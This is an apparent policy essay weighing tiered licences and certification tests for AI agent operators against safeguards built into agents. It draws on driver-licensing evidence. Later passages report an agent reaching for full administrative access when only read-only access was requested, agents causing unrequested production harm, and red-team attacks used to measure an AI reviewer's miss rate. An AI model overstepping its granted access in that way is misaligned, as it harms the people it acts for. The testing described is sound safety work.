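In tier 1, the bookkeeper's agent would work on a copy of the invoice folder and write reminders that nobody receives. In tier 2, it would use the real folder, and the harness would hold each reminder for an hour so the bookkeeper could cancel it. Such a delay makes an irreversible action reversible, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deletions. The agent could issue refunds without a colleague's approval only in tier 3, and the bookkeeper would still have to check each one.

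In the learner stage of GDL, drivers practise in real traffic with a supervisor beside them, while tier 1 operators practise where nothing can go badly wrong. That is safer, but it may teach them less. The approved high-stakes tasks in tier 2 are meant to provide the missing experience, because new drivers crash most when they first drive without a supervisor.

Operators would drop a tier if they switched off a safeguard, missed more than half of the planted errors in any three-month period, or had a serious incident that careful supervision would have prevented. The last rule would cause arguments, since people can blame the same incident on the operator, the model or the harness. Demotion also gives operators a reason to hide incidents. The scheme should therefore rely on the harness's logs where possible, and be more lenient with operators who report their own mistakes.

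### How much the agent does alone

What an agent may access and how independently it works are separate choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. In that paper, "operator" means only the most hands-on of the five roles. The last column shows which of the three tiers could allow each role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Tiers |
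|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request | All |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | All |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | 3 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only shut the agent down | None, except in a closed test environment |

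Access and independence should not both rise automatically with experience. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. A scheme that gave experienced operators' agents both live systems and full independence would leave the least supervision where errors would do the most harm. A tier 3 bookkeeper could reasonably act as an approver while the agent sorts invoices, but should return to the collaborator role when it issues refunds.

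Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which sound like licences but apply to the agent rather than the person. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that it never acts above a given level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular setting.

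A novice and an expert using the same agent would therefore have the same limit. The proposed tests measure how much help an agent needs from a user, but not whether a given user can provide it. A harness could easily combine the two ideas, though, by applying the lower of the limits set by the agent's certificate and the operator's tier.

### Existing schemes that sort users

AI companies already give some customers more access than others, but seldom because someone has shown that they can supervise an agent.

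OpenAI assigns organisations that use its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, to tiers based on how much credit they have bought. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, an organisation reaches the Build, Launch and Grow tiers after buying a total of $5, $100 and $500 of credit. The monthly usage limit is $500 in the Build tier and $200,000 in the Grow tier. The top tier once also required 30 days since the first payment, according to a reply in the forum thread *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*. The current requirements include no waiting period, so a company that has never run an agent can reach the top tier by buying enough credit.

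Anthropic's tiers come closer to sorting by experience. *Rate limits* explains that tiers depend on usage history and account standing, and that new organisations may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits. Anthropic adds that customers can't move up by making a deposit or purchase. But usage history shows how much an organisation has used the models and little about how well anyone supervised them. Both companies also set limits for whole organisations (OpenAI sets some for individual projects too), so a new employee gets the tier that colleagues earned.

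These tiers exist to manage capacity and prevent abuse. They limit the volume of requests but not how much harm each one can do. An agent can delete a database with very few requests, so an accident like the one at PocketOS could happen in the lowest tier.

Both companies look much harder at who the user is when they fear deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes Claude's safeguards for security professionals whose legitimate work Claude might otherwise block. It has three tiers:

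- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers similar tests on critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users.

The programme sorts applicants mainly by identity and purpose. Individuals must show photo identification and can apply only for Defense Access. Track record also counts towards Red Team Access. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work. But the experience required is in security testing, not in supervising agents. Applicants also don't have to spend time in one tier before applying for the next, so the programme lacks the main feature of GDL.

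OpenAI has a similar programme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The company considers identity, trust, risk and intended use when deciding who gets access, and a purchase doesn't guarantee it. Even Red customers need separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that the model went first to a small number of approved customers.

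Tiered permissions could usefully copy Daybreak's default setting. In OpenAI's Codex app, approved users' extra access is off until they switch it on. Similarly, a tier 3 operator's agent would start every task with tier 2 access, and the operator would unlock payments only for a task that needed them.

Employers can set limits too. An example settings file from Anthropic stops Claude Code from reading certain files likely to contain passwords, disables the mode that skips permission prompts, and overrides employees' own permission rules. Such a file could enforce much of tier 1. But when an employer distributes settings through Anthropic's servers, they apply to everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic doesn't yet support different settings for different groups. An employer might be able to install different files on novices' computers instead. In Anthropic's cyber programme, companies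 on the Enterprise plan can already assign access by role.

European drone rules base permissions on the pilot's tested knowledge and the danger of the flight. Under EU Regulation 2019/947, pilots of all but the lightest drones need an online course and exam for low-risk flights. To fly a heavier drone near people, they must also pass a second theory exam and certify that they have completed some practical training. The rules require no minimum number of flying hours for these flights, so the system is closer to a pair of certification tests than to GDL.

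Researchers designing permission systems for agents have focused on what users want. Michael and Roesner classified 21 such systems by how users state their wishes and how software interprets and enforces them, but included no category for a user's skill or experience. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an agent should share, and trained a model that predicted their choices with 85.1 per cent accuracy. They also found that people commonly allowed too much or too little. A system that learns a novice's preferences will also learn the novice's mistakes, so personalised permissions cannot replace tiers.

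### A worked comparison

Suppose that 500 novices and 500 experienced operators each have 10 high-stakes tasks to do. If 0.3 per cent of the novices' tasks and 0.2 per cent of the experienced operators' tasks result in harm, the novices cause 15 incidents and the experienced operators cause 10, for a total of 25. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured incident rates by experience.

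Suppose that a certification test cuts novices' risk by 5 per cent, a larger reduction than the trials of school driving courses would suggest and about half of what phishing training achieved. Suppose instead that tiered permissions bar novices from 4,000 of their 5,000 high-stakes tasks, or 80 per cent, and make the remaining 1,000 no safer.

| Scheme | Novices' tasks that go ahead | Barred tasks | Experienced operators' tasks | Total incidents |
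|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | – | 10 | 25 |
| Certification test | 14.25 | – | 10 | 24.25 |
| Tiers, if nobody ever does the barred tasks | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Tiers, if novices do them later at novice risk | 3 | 12 | 10 | 25 |
| Tiers, if novices do them later at experienced risk | 3 | 8 | 10 | 21 |

The total of 13 is the lowest but also the most misleading, because it assumes that 4,000 tasks are never done. Some of those tasks may have been worth the risk. People might also do them by hand and make mistakes, just as some older Danes may have switched from driving to riskier ways of travelling.

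When someone does the barred tasks eventually, the benefit depends on two numbers:

**share of novices' incidents prevented = share of their tasks barred × fall in risk by the time someone does them**

In the last row of the table, the tiers cut novices' risk by 80 per cent of one third, or about 27 per cent, and a certification test would have to cut it by as much to do as well. To beat a test that cuts risk by 5 per cent, the tiers need to reduce the risk of the barred tasks by just over 6.25 per cent.

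Experience might not meet even that low requirement. Operators probably get better at choosing tasks and limiting access as they gain experience, but they may also pay less attention. If the loss of attention outweighed the gain in skill and risk rose by a tenth, the barred tasks would cause 13.2 incidents and the total would be 26.2, slightly worse than with no scheme.

A safer way to get the benefit is to give the barred tasks to an experienced colleague straight away. This also brings the total to 21, even if the novices never improve. It takes up the colleague's time and doesn't help people who work alone. Within organisations, though, it makes tiers the better choice, unless a test turns out to be far more effective than driver education or phishing training has been. For people who work alone, the case for tiers depends on an improvement among novices that nobody has yet measured.

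### Why a clean record proves little

Harm is so rare that promoting anyone who avoids incidents would hardly separate good operators from bad ones. At the risks in the example, 97 per cent of novices would complete 10 high-stakes tasks without an incident, compared with 98 per cent of experienced operators. Even after 100 tasks, 74 per cent of novices and 82 per cent of experienced operators would have clean records. It would take about 1,000 tasks without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that someone's risk was below 0.3 per cent per task.

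An operator can complete hundreds of easy tasks and become confident without meeting a real hazard. Summer Yue became confident this way after weeks of success with a test inbox. A tiered scheme should therefore count only tasks similar to those the next tier unlocks.

Planted errors are far more informative, because the operator can fail on each one. An operator who catches 90 per cent of them has a 93 per cent chance of catching at least 8 out of 10, compared with 17 per cent for an operator who catches 60 per cent.

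But very few people might pass. Participants in Yan's experiment stopped about 60 per cent of overreach when they approved every action, and Anthropic's paid testers blocked only about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Someone who caught errors at the testers' average rate would have almost no chance of promotion. If most operators are like that, the scheme would ban high-stakes tasks almost permanently. The organisers would then have to lower the pass mark, which would let careless operators through, or make the errors easier to spot.

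Operators would probably check for errors more carefully if their promotion depended on it, and some would stop checking once promoted. Planted errors should therefore continue in tier 3, where operators who miss too many would lose their status. A one-time certification test does not check operators again after they pass.

Operators could also pad their task counts, for example by splitting one job into 20 trivial ones or having an agent rename files overnight. A minimum period in each tier and a daily limit on tasks that count would slow this down. Planting errors at random would make padding riskier, because a person who runs more tasks without reading the results will miss more of the planted errors. Padding is a much bigger problem for any scheme that relies on usage alone.

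### When a new model arrives

Experience with one AI model may be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by early December its page on Daybreak listed four later generations, numbered 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2. An operator who had learned GPT-5.5's usual mistakes might check GPT-6.2 for the wrong ones, or trust it too much because the older model had done well.

Access schemes change quickly too. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May, which OpenAI has since reorganised into Daybreak Blue and Red. The effect of a tier also depends on the model. With Daybreak Blue alone, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests than usual, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.

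Some experience would remain useful when the model changes. Understanding invoices, keeping separate backups and giving an agent access to only one folder will help a bookkeeper with any model. The experience that goes out of date is mostly knowledge of a particular agent's weaknesses. If a new model wiped out half of the improvement in the worked example, tiers would prevent two incidents instead of four, still more than the 0.75 the test would prevent.

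The usual reply is that operators should drop to a lower tier after a major change. This works only if they can regain their old tier quickly. Reaching tier 3 takes at least four months, and OpenAI released a new generation about every two months, so nobody would reach tier 3 if each release sent everyone back to the start. A better rule would move tier 3 operators to tier 2 for two weeks, or until they had caught 8 of 10 planted errors typical of the new model.

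Operators should return to an earlier tier when what the agent can do changes, not whenever its version number does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly proposes certificates that lapse when an agent gets a new tool or moves to a new setting. Developers could renew them faster after minor changes. Gaining the ability to make payments would send an agent's operators back to tier 2, but writing better emails would not.

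A certification test has the same problem in a worse form if the licence never expires, as under *The AI Driver's Licence*.

Safer models would weaken the case for either scheme. If a new model halved everyone's risk, a test and tiers would each prevent half as many incidents, but the tiers would still delay as much work. The tiers' limits should therefore loosen as agents improve, which requires someone to keep measuring how often agents cause harm.

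### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial could compare the two schemes. It should assign whole teams instead of individuals, because colleagues share accounts and would approve each other's tasks. One group of teams would take a certification test and then get full access, a second would work under the three tiers, and a third would do neither, to test whether either scheme is better than having none.

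As the dispute over DeKalb showed, the researchers should count harm among everyone assigned to each group, including people who never qualify for full access. They should also count harm from barred tasks that colleagues took over or that people did by hand. They should record how much useful work each group completed, because otherwise a scheme that just stopped people from using agents would look like a success.

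The trial would have to be large. In the worked example, a novice would cause an average of 0.0285 incidents after the test and 0.022 under tiers, assuming the barred tasks are done later at experienced operators' level of risk. The trial would need about 9,400 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level, compared with the roughly 5,400 students in each group in DeKalb. It would need somewhat more in practice, because people in the same team tend to have similar results. If each novice did 40 high-stakes tasks instead of 10, the trial would need only a quarter as many people.

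A trial would need about 200,000 novices in each group to detect the test's 5 per cent benefit over no scheme. A trial of realistic size could therefore show that tiers work better than the test, but not whether the test is better than no scheme.

Planted errors would give earlier results, since researchers can plant as many as they like. But they shouldn't be the main outcome, because better test performance may not reduce harm. Students who took DeKalb's long course drove better in road tests but crashed just as often.

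If randomly denying some teams the scheme is unacceptable, the organisers could randomise when each team starts. A quarter of the teams might start in each of January, April, July and October. In any month before October, researchers could compare teams that had started with teams that hadn't. If a new model came out in May, it would reach both groups at once, so the comparison would stay fair. The organisers should announce each team's date late and avoid exempting existing users. Otherwise, people would rush to get full access before their start date, as many teenagers rush to get licences before a stricter law takes effect.

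Follow-up should continue for at least a year after most people in the tiered group reach tier 3. If they have fewer incidents only before tier 3, and then cause as much harm on the postponed tasks as novices would have, the scheme has only delayed the harm. If they have fewer incidents per task than test-takers who have used agents for just as long, they have probably learned something from the tiers. If their advantage comes mostly from experienced colleagues taking over tasks, an employer could get the same result with a simple rule about who handles payments and live systems.

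## Could a licence for agent users be enforced, and what would it cost?

The comparison between tiers and a certification test assumed that every operator takes part. Some people drive without a licence, others ignore the limits on theirs, and police catch few of them. GDL still reduces crashes, partly because people other than the police help enforce it.

### How many people drive without a licence?

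Very little teenage driving in North Carolina is unlicensed. Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, studied about 90,000 two-car crashes between 1991 and 2016 in which police thought only one driver had contributed. They treated the other drivers as a random sample of people on the road. People who had never held a licence did 1.2 per cent of the driving at age 16 and 1.7 per cent at 17. In the five years after North Carolina made licensing stricter by introducing GDL, the share stayed at 1.3 per cent among 16-year-olds and rose only from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent among 17-year-olds.

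The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Unlicensed to Kill* (2011) found that 18.2 per cent of fatal American crashes from 2007 to 2009 involved a driver without a valid licence, including drivers whose licence had expired or been suspended. Using a similar definition, the Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Unlicensed Drivers on Washington Roads, 2020-2024* (2026) found that 15 per cent of drivers in the state's fatal crashes were unlicensed.

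*Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California* (Brar, 2012) compared at-fault drivers with innocent ones in fatal two-car crashes. For the amount they drove, unlicensed drivers were 2.7 times as likely as licensed drivers to cause such a crash, and drivers with suspended licences were 2.6 times as likely.

In the AAA Foundation's data, 43 per cent of drivers without a valid licence were at or above the legal alcohol limit, compared with 19 per cent of licensed drivers. People who ignore licensing rules tend to ignore other rules, so a licence would not necessarily have made the unlicensed drivers safe.

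If the same is true of agent operators, a licence could work with a little evasion but not with a lot. Suppose unlicensed operators are 2.7 times as likely as licensed ones to cause harm in each task. If they run 2 per cent of all tasks, they cause about 5 per cent of the harm. If they run 30 per cent, they cause 54 per cent, and training licensed operators does not reduce that harm.

### Why GDL works with little policing

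Curry, Pfeiffer and Elliott (2017), in *Compliance With and Enforcement of Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions*, estimated that New Jersey's intermediate drivers broke the passenger limit on 8.3 per cent of trips and the night limit on 3.1 per cent. Even when a driver crashed while breaking a limit, police cited the driver for the violation in only 19 per cent of cases where the driver was responsible for the crash, and 10 per cent where the driver wasn't.

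The night figure overstates compliance, because most trips take place in the daytime anyway. If teenagers would otherwise make 6 per cent of their trips during the restricted hours, a rate of 3.1 per cent would mean that the rule prevented only about half of those trips.

Surveys that count people instead of trips find far more rule-breaking. NZ Transport Agency's *Call for parents to get behind teen driving rules* reports a survey of 574 New Zealand parents, in which nearly half of teenage drivers had broken at least one licence condition, often with a parent's permission. University research reported by the NZ Herald put the figure above 80 per cent for teenagers on restricted licences. A teenager who once drove a friend home counts as a rule-breaker in these surveys but barely affects the share of trips that break the rules.

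Part of GDL needs no policing at all, because the licensing office simply refuses to issue the next licence early. Foss (2009), in *Using Research to Drive Public Policy*, argues that North Carolina's scheme kept working without continual spending on enforcement because it changed the licensing process itself. (Foss works at the research centre that advised the state on young drivers.)

Police officers in surveys mostly supported graduated driver licensing (GDL), but they didn't know its details and gave it low priority. Parents do much of the remaining enforcement, since they often own the car and notice when it comes home. NHTSA considers them often the best people to enforce the limits. Belsham et al. (2020) interviewed 16 parents in the Australian Capital Territory and found that they were willing to impose extra limits on their children but lacked knowledge about the legal ones.

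Insurance gives parents a financial reason to care whether their children follow their licence conditions. IFSO Scheme's *No insurance cover if licence conditions breached* (2016) warns that insurers in New Zealand usually refuse to pay when a driver has broken licence conditions, and that many parents have had to pay for the damage to both cars. An insurer must still pay if the customer can prove that the breach didn't contribute to the accident, but this is often difficult. A breach can also bring 35 demerit points and a $100 fine, according to Drive, a New Zealand government website. Drivers lose their licence if they collect 100 points in two years, which they can do with three breaches.

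Young drivers are also easy to recognise, and New Jersey made them easier to spot in May 2010 by requiring them to display a decal on the car. Intermediate drivers' crash rate fell by 9.5 per cent after the change. Yet Palumbo and colleagues (2018), in *Young Driver Compliance With Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions*, found almost no change in how often these drivers broke the night and passenger limits. Perhaps they took more care in general because they knew that others could identify them.

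Policing may still add to the benefit of licensing. NHTSA describes a New Jersey study in which fatal teenage crashes fell by 43 per cent after a campaign of publicity and police checks began in 2010, eight years after GDL. But the state introduced the decals in the same year, so the campaign may not explain the whole fall.

### Who could check an operator's licence?

A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers can enforce a licence more easily than a driver licensing office can. The company can check the customer's account before every session and refuse any action the licence doesn't cover, whereas a car starts for anyone with the key. AI companies already run identity checks on a small scale, asking some cybersecurity users for photo identification.

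Employers are in a similar position to the parents of teenage drivers, because they own the accounts, pay for the damage and can read the logs. They may also be lax, like the New Zealand parents who let their teenagers break the rules, because a manager with a deadline might let an unlicensed employee borrow a colleague's login. If the firm's insurance depended on operators being licensed, the manager would have a reason to refuse.

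Payment providers could enforce limits on spending. Banks already have to identify their customers, so a bank could decline payments from an agent whose operator lacks the right licence, or ask the account holder to confirm them. But the bank would need to know that an agent made the payment, and an agent that types saved card details into an ordinary web page may look just like its operator.

A young face or an R plate can suggest that a driver is a novice, but someone who receives an email from an agent can't tell whether a novice is running it. Agents could carry a digital credential showing the operator's licence tier, but this would help only if websites and other services checked it.

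### Ways round the licence

Downloadable models are the largest gap in enforcement. Once someone has a model on their own computer, no AI company can see the tasks or cut off access, and the user can remove any licence check from the software. Employers and payment providers could still control some of what the agent can access, so a licence requirement for using a company's payment system would apply whichever model the agent used.

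Foreign services present a similar problem. A government can order domestic companies to check licences, but the AI driver's licence proposal acknowledges that customers can switch to a foreign provider that doesn't. Strict domestic rules could even push the least careful operators towards companies that take the least care.

Shared accounts are hard to detect. A provider might look for several sessions running at once, but one licensed person running several agents produces the same pattern.

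The share of operators who hold a licence can overstate compliance, because an operator may run dozens of agents, whereas a driver can drive only one car at a time. If 99 licensed operators run one agent each and one unlicensed operator runs 100, then 99 per cent of operators have complied, but just over half of the agents have an unlicensed operator. Enforcement should therefore concentrate on the heaviest users, and a licence should limit how many agents its holder may run at once.

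### Deliberate misuse

A competence test doesn't stop a capable person with bad intentions, and a training course might even make a fraudster better at running agents. Identity checks and revocable access have a better chance of stopping such people, because they make offenders easier to trace and let a provider block them.

Brar reports that California's studies consistently found fewer crashes and offences among drivers after the state suspended their licences, even though most of them kept driving. They drove less, and more carefully, to avoid attention. Impounding cars reduced crashes further. DeYoung found in 1999 that unlicensed and suspended drivers whose cars the authorities impounded later had 25 per cent fewer crashes than similar drivers who kept theirs, or 38 per cent fewer among repeat offenders. Closing an operator's account is more like impounding a car than suspending a licence,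 since it removes the means to run agents as well as the permission.

But DeYoung's comparison was not a randomised trial, and few of those drivers meant to crash. A determined criminal who loses one account will look for another, and can download a model more easily than most people can replace a car.

Background checks come closer to screening for intent. Siegel and colleagues found in 2019 that American states requiring them for all gun sales had homicide rates about 15 per cent lower than states without them, after adjusting for other differences, but this association doesn't show that the checks caused the difference. The checks also depend on criminal records, so they would miss a first-time offender. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of people who have misused AI.

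Identity checks may fail with the people who most want to hide. In the AAA Foundation's data on drivers in fatal crashes who were physically able to flee, 35 per cent of unlicensed drivers left the scene, compared with 4 per cent of licensed ones. More recently, AAA reported that 40 per cent of identified hit-and-run drivers in fatal crashes had no valid licence. It also cites research suggesting that drivers are less likely to flee when they expect to be caught, which is the best argument for making operators traceable.

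From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify users' identities before letting them post. By the regulator's count, the share of malicious comments fell by only about one percentage point in the first year. Insulting strangers is a much less serious offence than fraud, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect that recording users' identities will stop most abuse.

### The cost to people kept out

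GDL makes teenagers drive less, but most seem to cope with the restrictions. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* links it to 16 per cent fewer driving trips at age 16, but no fall in total trips. In a Californian survey it cites, about 91 per cent of licensed teenagers felt little inconvenience from the limits on night driving and passengers.

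The effects on work and school are larger. *Driving, Dropouts, and Drive-Throughs* (Bostwick and Severen, 2022) compared American states that introduced GDL at different times. Where 16-year-olds could legally leave school, GDL cut the share of them who were working or looking for work by 1.76 percentage points (7.5 per cent) and the share who were out of school by 1.15 points (30 per cent).

Where the law already kept 16-year-olds in school, GDL had no such effect on dropping out, which makes other explanations less likely. In Bostwick and Severen's model, teenagers work less because they lose their way of getting to a job, and get more schooling because they have less access to leisure. An agent licence would probably reduce work without increasing schooling, because a novice who can't use an agent at work loses a tool but has no obvious reason to study more.

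Licensing an occupation can keep many people out of it and raise prices. Blair and Chung compared workers on either side of American state borders and estimated that requiring a licence cuts the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. A 2015 White House review found higher prices under stricter licensing in nine of 11 studies, but better quality in only two of 12. Many of these licences take months or years to earn, so a course of five to twelve hours for agent users should deter far fewer people. Tiers that take four months to climb might deter more, especially freelancers, who would have to turn down work in the meantime.

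The burden of an agent licence would probably fall more heavily on poorer people. Among 17-year-olds from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in North Carolina, those who had never held a licence did 3.6 per cent of the driving around the time graduated driver licensing (GDL) began, compared with 1.3 per cent among 17-year-olds from other neighbourhoods. Fees and paperwork may explain some of that gap, and an agent licence would involve both.

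### The cost to privacy

An agent may read its operator's email, bank statements and medical letters. A licence check could tie this information to a verified name, even for people who now use a service under a pseudonym. It would also create a store of identity documents worth stealing. In 2011, while South Korea's real-name rule was in force, hackers took personal data on about 35 million users of one company's websites. The country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year.

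A better design would keep users' names from the AI company and their tasks from the licensing body. The licensing body could check someone's identity once and issue a digital token that reveals only the holder's licence tier. A court could order the two to match their records after a serious incident. But the less a token reveals, the easier it is to lend, so the scheme would involve either some sharing or some loss of privacy.

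### Would incumbents or officials capture the licence?

Critics of AI licensing argue that the people writing the rules would serve themselves. Established companies could use a licence to keep out competitors, and officials could fill the exam with politically convenient rules, whether or not they related to safety. Some critics add that an international body would give rival governments a say over what software people may use.

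Occupational licensing supports this objection. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told people who weren't dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law. A licence for agent users would create similar incentives. A large AI company could support an identity check that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and a training firm could lobby for a longer course.

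Defenders can reply that driving licences have largely escaped this, because existing drivers gain little from keeping others off the road. Foss also reports that North Carolina's legislators chose limits for teenage drivers after researchers had identified when and how teenagers crashed. This reply works only if someone collects comparable data on agents. Without incident rates, nobody can show that a rule is useless, so those who benefit from it can defend it indefinitely.

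The law should end the licensing scheme after, say, three years unless an independent evaluation finds that it has reduced harm. AI companies and course providers should have no vote on what the licence requires. They would also gain less from a narrow licence than from one that every user needs.

### When the cost is worth paying

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much harm a licence must prevent. Each novice would have caused an average of 0.03 incidents over 10 high-stakes tasks. The test prevented 5 per cent of these incidents, and tiers prevented about 27 per cent. Suppose the test takes eight hours, tiers take 20 hours of the novice's and colleagues' time, and an hour is worth €30.

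| | Certification test | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per novice | €240 | €600 |
| Incidents prevented per novice | 0.0015 | 0.008 |
| Average damage per incident at which the scheme breaks even | €160,000 | €75,000 |

If each novice did 100 such tasks and the percentage reductions stayed the same, the break-even figures would fall to €16,000 and €7,500. They would rise if the scheme delayed valuable work, or if the careful people who complied already caused little harm.

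A licence would cost too much to justify for the bookkeeper's payment reminders and for most private use. In the first hypothetical example, 1,000 operators caused €10,000 of damage a year, or €10 each. A €240 test would therefore take 24 years to pay for itself, even if it prevented every incident.

Tiers could be worthwhile for people whose agents can move large sums, change live systems or handle many other people's records, particularly in organisations where an experienced colleague can take over the dangerous tasks. These operators are also the easiest to reach, because an employer controls their access. A test alone would be justified only if incidents were about twice as damaging.

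Identity checks need a separate calculation because one successful attack can do enormous damage. Checking a million users at €5 each would cost €5 million, so the checks would have to prevent at least that much harm to break even. That seems achievable for the few capabilities that could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid, where the provider could also check far fewer people. If checks were required for ordinary office work, criminals could switch to a downloaded model, while everyone else would pay for the checks and lose some privacy.

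## Would limits built into the agent prevent more harm than a licence?

Licensing is expensive partly because every operator has to get a licence. The alternative is to change the agent or its harness so that the same mistake does less damage, whoever makes it. Probably more than half of the total harm is harm that even a competent operator can't prevent, and these changes could prevent some of that too.

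### Safer cars or safer drivers

Driving schools have tried to prevent skids with skid courses, but researchers haven't shown that these reduce crashes. Car makers have tried to prevent skids with electronic stability control. When its computer predicts a loss of control, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power, often without the driver noticing. US rules have required it on all new cars and light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) since the 2012 model year.

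Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared fatal crashes in the last few model years before a vehicle gained the system with those in the first few years after. To allow for the number of vehicles on the road, Kahane divided each count by crashes that the system could hardly have affected, such as those on dry roads where another driver was at fault. For cars that rolled over, the calculation was:

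**Without stability control:** 353 rollovers ÷ 1,437 comparison crashes = 0.246

**With stability control:** 98 rollovers ÷ 986 comparison crashes = 0.099

This is a fall of 60 per cent. Fatal single-vehicle crashes of all kinds, except those that hit pedestrians or cyclists, fell by 38 per cent for cars (confidence interval 30 to 45) and 56 per cent for light trucks (50 to 61). Fatal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists showed no reliable change, because most of those drivers had not lost control of the vehicle.

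Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision, also greatly reduces front-to-rear crashes. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) linked data on 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 American states and found 49 per cent fewer of these crashes among vehicles with it. The reduction rose from 46 per cent for 2015–2017 models to 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models. The version that detects pedestrians cut crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. Car makers took part in the study, so it wasn't fully independent.

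Comparing these systems with licensing requires counting all crashes, not just the kind each system targets. In 2007 NHTSA estimated that stability control had cut all police-reported crashes by 8 per cent for cars and 10 per cent for light trucks. The table compares this estimate with the results of the pooled trials of school courses and the NHTSA meta-analysis of GDL.

| Measure | People it covers | Change in all crashes |
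|---|---|---|
| School driving course | Learner drivers | 3% more students crashed (2% fewer to 8% more) |
| GDL | New teenage drivers | 16% fewer at age 16, 11% fewer at 17, no reliable change at 18 |
| Stability control | Drivers of every age | 8% fewer in cars, 10% fewer in light trucks |

For a 16-year-old, GDL looks about twice as effective as stability control, but it covers few people for a short time. Stability control protects every driver for as long as the car lasts. If 16-year-olds had 2 per cent of all crashes, cutting theirs by 16 per cent would remove 0.3 per cent of the total, while putting stability control in every car would remove 8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the GDL figure includes the effect of less driving, and the 2007 estimate for stability control came from early models, many of them expensive. Stability control also does more against serious crashes.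 The U.S. Department of Transportation summarises a study of ten years of data that found a 33 per cent lower risk of a fatal crash.

For AI agents, the choice depends partly on who causes the harm. If novice operators cause most of it, limits on novices could prevent much of it. Nobody knows whether they do, which is a reason to prefer a safeguard that covers everyone.

### An AI reviewer in place of the operator

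Automated review, such as Claude Code's auto mode, is the closest thing agents have to stability control. An AI reviewer blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the attempt. An operator might easily have approved it, just as most of the paid testers approved their dangerous commands.

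Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode.

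These percentages are not the risk per session, because they leave out every session that the system didn't flag. Suppose it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 | 72 |

If the system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind, or how many flagged sessions it examined. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more careful or had safer tasks.

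The comparison has one advantage over the experiment with paid testers, because the people in it were doing their own work and had something to lose. Both results favour automated review, so it probably reduces harm, but the fall from 6.3 to 2.4 per cent is a poor estimate of how much.

Outside testing gives a better idea of what the reviewer misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The second figure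 may be too low, since Anthropic could adjust the reviewer to catch the shared attacks.

The 7 per cent doesn't apply to ordinary work, where harmful actions are rarer and less malicious. It also doesn't measure false alarms, and people will be tempted to turn off a reviewer that often blocks useful work. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about one session in ten included a block.

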